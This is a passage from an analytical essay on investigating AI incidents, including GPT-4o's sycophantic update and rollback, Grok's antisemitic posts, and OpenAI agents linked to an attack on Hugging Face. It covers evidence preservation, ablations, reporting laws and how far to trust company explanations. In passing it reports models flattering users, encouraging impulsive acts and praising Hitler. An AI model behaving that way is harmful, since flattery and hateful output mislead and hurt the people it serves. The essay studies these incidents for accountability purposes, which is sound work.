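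3. *The serving settings.* Filters, routing and the amount of randomness in word choice can all change an answer, so they must match the original ones.
4. *The change logs.* These can reveal changes that the company left out of its explanation.
5. *The evaluation results.* Test scores and testers' notes from before the release would show what the company knew and when.
6. *The training variants.* These are versions trained with and without each suspected change, which an ablation needs.

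*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a way to decide which records matter for a given incident. It treats an incident as a chain of causes, which can include system factors (such as training, system prompts and the code around the model), contextual factors (such as the task and the information the model receives) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). Its examples of system factors include the GPT-4o update and Grok's May edit. Grok's July failure probably involved both system and contextual factors, since xAI blamed a code update and revived instructions, and said hateful threads had also shaped the replies.

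The framework separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep and show investigators on request. The records it identifies are activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about any tools. A company could then report an incident promptly without publishing users' conversations, while keeping the evidence for investigators.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how soon it disappears, and advise investigators to start with the most volatile items they can reach. The table below applies this order to the 2025 cases.

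| Evidence, most volatile first | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime state: values computed during an answer | Little use for a fault spread over millions of chats | Little use if the prompt caused the fault |
| Context window: the text the model received | System prompt and any stored memories | Full prompt behind the piglet reply in May; all instructions in force on 8 July |
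| Logs | Chats from 25 to 29 April, labelled by version | Access log for the May edit; code change and replies from July |
| Retrieval stores | Users' memories as they stood in April | Posts and search results that Grok fetched |
| Model artifacts | The withdrawn version HH, its predecessor GG and the rejected candidates | The version of Grok running at the time, and any separate model that analysed posts |
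| Training lineage: data, settings and steps | Thumbs data, reward weights and dataset versions | Needed to test whether training made Grok more responsive to the instructions |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also set out what investigators at each level of access can collect, preserve, analyse and report. To preserve evidence, a developer should hash and sign the weights and datasets so that an investigator can later check that nobody has altered them. A company that deploys someone else's model should copy its logs and stored documents and freeze its configuration. An outsider can save conversations along with their times and the API version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that developers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence and that outsiders have no established way to prove which version produced an answer. Both gaps matter for rollbacks.

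An investigator with access to HH and GG could first give both the same questions under the same system prompt, then change the prompt and add or remove memories. None of this requires new training. Testing the thumbs reward signal and the fresher data would take more work, because there are four versions to compare: one with neither change, one with only the thumbs signal, one with only the fresher data, and one with both, which is HH. GG may differ from HH in other ways too, so a clean experiment would probably mean training the other three versions from the same starting point.

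Each further change doubles the number of versions, so five changes would give 32. Removing one change at a time from HH would take only five new versions. But if two changes could each have made the model sycophantic by itself, removing only one would leave it sycophantic, and the experiment would wrongly rule out both. Random differences between training runs can also affect the results, so OpenAI might have to train the most important versions more than once.

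The Grok incidents would take much less work to investigate. For July, an outsider could rerun a sample of xAI's ablations on the retained model, adding and removing lines of text. For May, an outsider could answer most of the open questions from the access log and the text of the edit, without any experiment.

### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents. None of these requirements applied when OpenAI and xAI withdrew their faulty versions in 2025, and they probably would not cover similar cases today.

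Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These include any that lead to death, serious harm to a person's health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An update that made a model flatter users would qualify only if someone could link it to such harm. Grok's antisemitic posts might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, but regulators would have to decide. A voluntary code of practice for these developers includes a commitment to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security.

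Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A rule like this would have been useful before both companies' rollbacks. However, a general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

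California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers injuries or deaths from stolen weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model's flattery or hateful posts would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but also targets severe risks, so it probably would not cover such behavior either. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

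None of these laws expressly requires a developer to keep the weights of a withdrawn chatbot. A company could therefore file every report on time and still delete the model before an investigator could run it.

### Promises to keep retired weights

Anthropic made the clearest promise on this point in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), where it said it would preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not give outsiders access, and it would protect a short-lived version like HH only if Anthropic counted each update as a released model.

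OpenAI and xAI do not appear to have made a similar general promise. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its internal model after the Hugging Face incident, so it can keep a withdrawn model when it has a reason to. It has not said publicly whether it kept HH.

### Objections to sharing records

Security is a serious objection to outside access, because a company cannot get its weights back once a thief has copied them. Attackers also target outside investigators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026, and that in May someone tried to reach its internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Investigators could avoid much of this risk by working under supervision on the company's own computers, where they could question the model and record its answers without copying the weights.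 This arrangement would suit HH well, since OpenAI had already released it to ChatGPT's users, but a model that can break into other companies' systems needs much stricter isolation.

ChatGPT's logs contain people's medical, legal and family problems, so privacy is a strong reason not to hand them over in bulk. But an investigator who can run the weights needs fewer logs, because invented conversations are enough to test whether HH flattered people more than GG did. To find out how often HH flattered people in ordinary use, the investigator could write a grading program for OpenAI to run on its own logs, and OpenAI would share only the totals. Privacy is a weaker objection for Grok, because its replies on X were public.

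Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, one copy would cost about $40 a month. Maintaining old serving software costs more, and training new variants could cost far more. Inquiries also take employees' time, and in August OpenAI told METR that reconstructing the full data METR wanted would take substantial additional time. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to store every released version, but to train new variants only after serious incidents.

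Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to assess, because they cannot tell whether a redaction protects a valuable method or hides an embarrassing fact. Still, an investigator could report that removing the thumbs signal had cut flattery from, say, 60 to 35 per cent of answers without revealing how OpenAI calculated the signal or what data it used. METR's statement about redactions is a useful model.

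Critics of voluntary inquiries object that companies keep too much control. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. If companies would not agree to such access, the commenter suggested, the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity. If lawmakers used California's definition of a critical safety incident as the threshold, it would not normally cover the GPT-4o update or Grok's posts. Voluntary access can be quick, which matters when some of the evidence is short-lived. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and nine days later it had an agreement with METR.

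## How far a company's uncheckable account should change an outsider's mind

METR could test some of OpenAI's claims about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave it records. For the GPT-4o update and the Grok incidents, outsiders still depend largely on the companies' word. Philosophers call such accounts testimony and have argued for centuries about when to believe them. OpenAI and xAI also had a stake in their accounts because each was explaining its own failure to customers, investors and possible plaintiffs.

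### Trust by default or trust with reasons

David Hume argued in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles* that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Most people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Hume considered witnesses less credible when they contradict each other, are few in number, have a stake in what they say, or either hesitate or protest too strongly.

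His contemporary Thomas Reid thought trust came first. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, reproduces passages from 1764 in which Reid describes two natural tendencies that fit together. People are inclined to say what they think and to believe what others tell them. Reid wrote that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. In his view, children believe everything until someone deceives them, and adults keep much of this trust.

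The philosopher C. A. J. Coady revived Reid's side of the argument in 1992. He objected that people cannot collect the evidence Hume asks for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Someone checking Alice's word may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable, and so on. Few people have time to confirm for themselves what they have heard about history or medicine. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady therefore treated testimony as a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

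Some philosophers on Hume's side reply that a listener needs evidence only about this speaker, on this subject and on this occasion. Such evidence is easier to get, but requiring it may still be too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems right to believe the answer. Default trust has the opposite problem, because it seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger whenever the reader has no reason to doubt the claim.

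When a company explains its own failure, the two sides come close to agreeing. Reid wrote that even the worst people never lie without "some temptation", and both companies had a temptation to lie. His modern followers also stop trusting by default when a listener has good reason to think a statement false or unlikely to be true. A company's stake in the answer may not be reason enough. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that lacking good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity is different from having good grounds to distrust it. The dispute matters more for routine details. Reid would accept OpenAI's statement that the rollback took about 24 hours, while Hume would want to know how often companies get such things wrong.

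A sincere explanation can also be wrong. OpenAI's engineers could honestly believe that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic and still be mistaken. Hume allowed for this when he asked whether a witness might "deceive or be deceived".

It is also hard to tell who is vouching for a company statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 47-member United Nations commission whose report could describe population trends in three regions even though no member knew all three before the report came out. Similarly, OpenAI's post of 2 May could have combined findings from several teams without anyone having checked the whole explanation. The shame of being caught in a falsehood, which Hume relied on, is also weaker when nobody signs the statement. Babuschkin posted about the February edit under his own name, but xAI named no author for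 its statements in May and July.

### Which of Goldman's tests work here

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree and identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use. People judging OpenAI's or xAI's explanations have a harder task because the company is usually the only expert that has seen the records.

| Kind of evidence | What an outsider can do with it here |
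|---|---|
| The expert's arguments | Check the parts that need no internal records, such as whether the times agree, and see whether the company answers objections |
| Agreement from other experts | Very little so far, because outside experts lack the records and many people who agree learned the explanation from the company |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | Accept that both companies employ people who know how to train models, which is a reason to trust their competence but not their candour |
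| Interests and biases | Ask which explanations would cost the company least |
| Track record | Compare the company's earlier claims with facts that came out later |

Goldman separates the statements in an argument that a novice can check from those that only experts can. For example, anyone could see roughly when Grok stopped replying on 8 July, but only xAI could say how its ablations had turned out. A novice who cannot follow the technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman treats answering objections as a modest sign of expertise. xAI does not do well on this test, since its July thread did not mention the other prompt change that critics had already noticed. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. Similarly, a thorough and readable postmortem may partly reflect a company's good writers.

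Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough to make a reader cautious about results that suit a sponsor, though the companies may have tested more promising drugs.

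Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's claims when they are made can sometimes judge them later, because some claims become easier to check with time. Today only specialists can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see for themselves.

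The Times investigation supported OpenAI's admission that testers had doubts, but gave some reason to question its statement that none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both claims were about what people did and said, so checking them reveals little about how well OpenAI identifies causes. Outsiders have at least partly tested one causal claim in these cases, xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views, and Willison's results agreed with it. One partial success is a very short track record, and that fault was much easier to investigate than the others.

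### The likelihood-ratio rule

To decide how far an explanation should change their minds, outsiders can ask how likely the company would be to give it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The rule is:

odds after hearing the explanation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70.

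Suppose an outsider is 30 per cent confident that a certain change caused a chatbot's bad behaviour, and the company then blames that change. The company would give this explanation 80 per cent of the time if it were true and, because it is convenient, 40 per cent of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such incidents, the change would be responsible for 300, and the company would blame it in 240 of those. The company would also blame it in 280 of the other 700. The explanation would therefore be true in 240 of the 520 incidents where the company gave it, so the outsider's confidence should rise from 30 to 46 per cent.

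Now suppose the explanation is an embarrassing admission, which the company would still make 80 per cent of the time if it were true but only 5 per cent of the time if it were false. The outsider would hear it in 240 incidents where it was true and 35 where it was false, so an admission the outsider heard would be true 87 per cent of the time.

These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for AI companies. An outsider can try several values to see how much the answer depends on them. The table holds the chance of hearing a true explanation fixed at 80 per cent.

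| Belief before | After, if the company would say it 40% of the time when false | After, if 20% | After, if 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 87% |
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 96% |

The 80 per cent is probably too high when the true cause is embarrassing, because companies often keep quiet about such causes. If the company would admit the true cause only 20 per cent of the time, and would make the same admission 5 per cent of the time if it were false, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 4. The outsider's belief then rises from 30 per cent to 63 per cent, not 87 per cent. If the company would give the same explanation whatever had happened, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 30 per cent.

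Although embarrassment discourages lies, engineers in a hurry may sincerely blame the most recent change when something else was responsible. If such mistakes raise the chance of a false admission from 5 to 25 per cent, the outsider should end up at 58 per cent. Such mistakes are a particular worry with OpenAI's account, which the company published four days after the rollback began.

Goldman applies the same rule to agreement among experts. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a company's convenient explanation has raised an outsider's belief in it from 30 to 46 per cent. If an engineer reached the same conclusion through a separate experiment, also with a likelihood ratio of 2, belief should rise to 63 per cent. Newspapers that merely report the company's explanation would have been just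 as likely to report it if it were false, so belief should stay at 46 per cent however many of them do.

### Features that make an account sound credible

OpenAI's admission that it overrode its testers' doubts is credible because it was embarrassing, although a company may confess to a small fault to hide a larger one. Customers would probably forgive a technical error, such as a badly balanced reward signal, more easily than a product designed to keep them coming back. The Times later reported that whether users returned daily had become an important measure at OpenAI, which the company's posts barely mentioned. This does not show that the admission was a diversion, but it does make the admission less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears. Admitting something everyone already knows does even less damage. When xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" in July, anyone who had seen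 the posts already knew about it.

A company can easily make up a precise detail, such as the time xAI gave for the May edit. But a false time is riskier than a vague statement, because it is easier to disprove if a court or a former employee later produces the access log. This risk deters a company less if it doesn't expect anyone else to see the log. Hume gave most weight to witnesses who had a lot to lose and who described events so public that others were bound to catch any lie. The edit was not public, so the exact time should make outsiders trust xAI's account only slightly more. Even if the time is right, xAI could still be wrong about whether anyone had authorised the edit.

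Hedging is harder to interpret. Hume distrusted hesitant witnesses as well as insistent ones, but an honest engineer who has not finished investigating should hesitate, so OpenAI's early caution was reasonable. However, its statement that each change "may have played a part" would still hold even if memory turned out to have caused nearly all the damage. A company that hedged out of candour would ideally give a firmer answer later, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since May 2025. The longer this continues, the more evasive the hedging looks, although OpenAI may have moved on to other work.

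DiResta pointed out that the May edit was the second time xAI had blamed Grok's behaviour on someone acting alone. A company that has got away with an excuse may well use it again. Suppose this raises the chance that xAI would blame a lone employee when none was responsible from 40 to 60 per cent. An outsider who was 30 per cent confident that an employee had acted alone should then become only 36 per cent confident after hearing the explanation, rather than 46. But a company with weak controls is also more likely to have a second unauthorised edit. If that raises the outsider's initial confidence to 40 per cent, the explanation should raise it to 47, almost the same as after the first excuse. Repetition is therefore better evidence of poor controls than of dishonesty. In July xAI blamed its own code update, which is a small reason to think it doesn't automatically blame a lone employee.

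A successful fix can provide little or no evidence for a company's explanation of what went wrong. The rollback undid every change in the April update at once, so it should have reduced the flattery whether the thumbs signal or fresher data had caused it. The improvement therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation (the likelihood ratio is 1). A complete failure would have been more informative, because it would have counted against every change in the update. A fix that removes only the suspected cause is a better test. xAI's deletion of the three lines could have been such a test, but xAI also withdrew part of the published prompt and released a new model within about a day.

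### Whether missing evidence should count against a company

Both companies have withheld most of the records that could settle these questions. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, this should make an outsider more suspicious of a company only if the company would be more likely to withhold records when its explanation is false than when it is true.

Almost any company would keep its reward settings and its users' conversations private. If it would do so 90 per cent of the time when its explanation was true and 98 per cent of the time when it was false, an outsider who starts out 30 per cent confident in the explanation should drop only to 28 per cent. xAI's omission of its ablation results should lower confidence more, because xAI had already published the instructions it blamed, and a few percentages would have strengthened its case while revealing little to competitors. If a company with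 a true explanation would leave out such figures half the time, and one with a false explanation 90 per cent of the time, the same outsider should drop from 30 per cent to 19. There may be innocent reasons for the omission, such as a small or messy experiment, but then the experiment was weaker than xAI's thread suggested.

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. This was reasonable because the goldsmith was the person best able to show what the stones were worth.

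Modern American rules for lost digital records are more cautious. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when someone had a duty to keep records because of a lawsuit, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order steps to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to keep the other side from using them. Many of the GPT-4o lawsuits are in California's state courts, where the standard jury instruction also requires intent before jurors may draw that conclusion.

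The intent requirement makes sense as a matter of probability. People who destroy records to keep them from an opponent presumably expect the records to hurt them, while someone who loses them through carelessness could just as easily have lost helpful ones.

A fast rollback is not evidence of this kind of intent and should not count against a company, even though it ends outside testing. Grok was praising Hitler in public, and GPT-4o was encouraging people to act on impulse, so leaving either version online for researchers would have caused more harm to users. Both honest and dishonest companies would have withdrawn them.

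Withdrawing a version from public use is different from deleting it. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that "GPT‑4o traffic is now using this previous version". This means that it was sending users' requests to a different model, not that it had erased the withdrawn one. A stored copy can't flatter users who have no access to it, so the safety reason for a rollback is not a reason to delete it. A company might still delete old weights to reduce the risk of theft, or because it routinely clears out short-lived versions.

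There is no public evidence that OpenAI deleted HH. If it did, the timing would matter, because under the federal rule a company must keep records once it should expect a lawsuit in which they would be relevant. Deleting HH in May 2025 under a routine policy might not have breached any duty to Adam Raine's parents, who sued that August, though OpenAI would still have had to consider claims that other users might bring. The deletion would have been harder to defend after families began suing over sycophancy, and harder still if OpenAI had kept other short-lived versions and deleted only HH.

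An outsider does not need to prove a breach of duty before becoming more suspicious, because nobody is being punished. But the reasoning behind the legal rule still applies: deleting the rolled-back version should count heavily against the company only if it probably knew that the version could contradict its account. After a routine deletion, an outsider who was 46 per cent confident in the company's explanation would have no reason to become less confident, but would have lost the best chance of finding out whether it was true.
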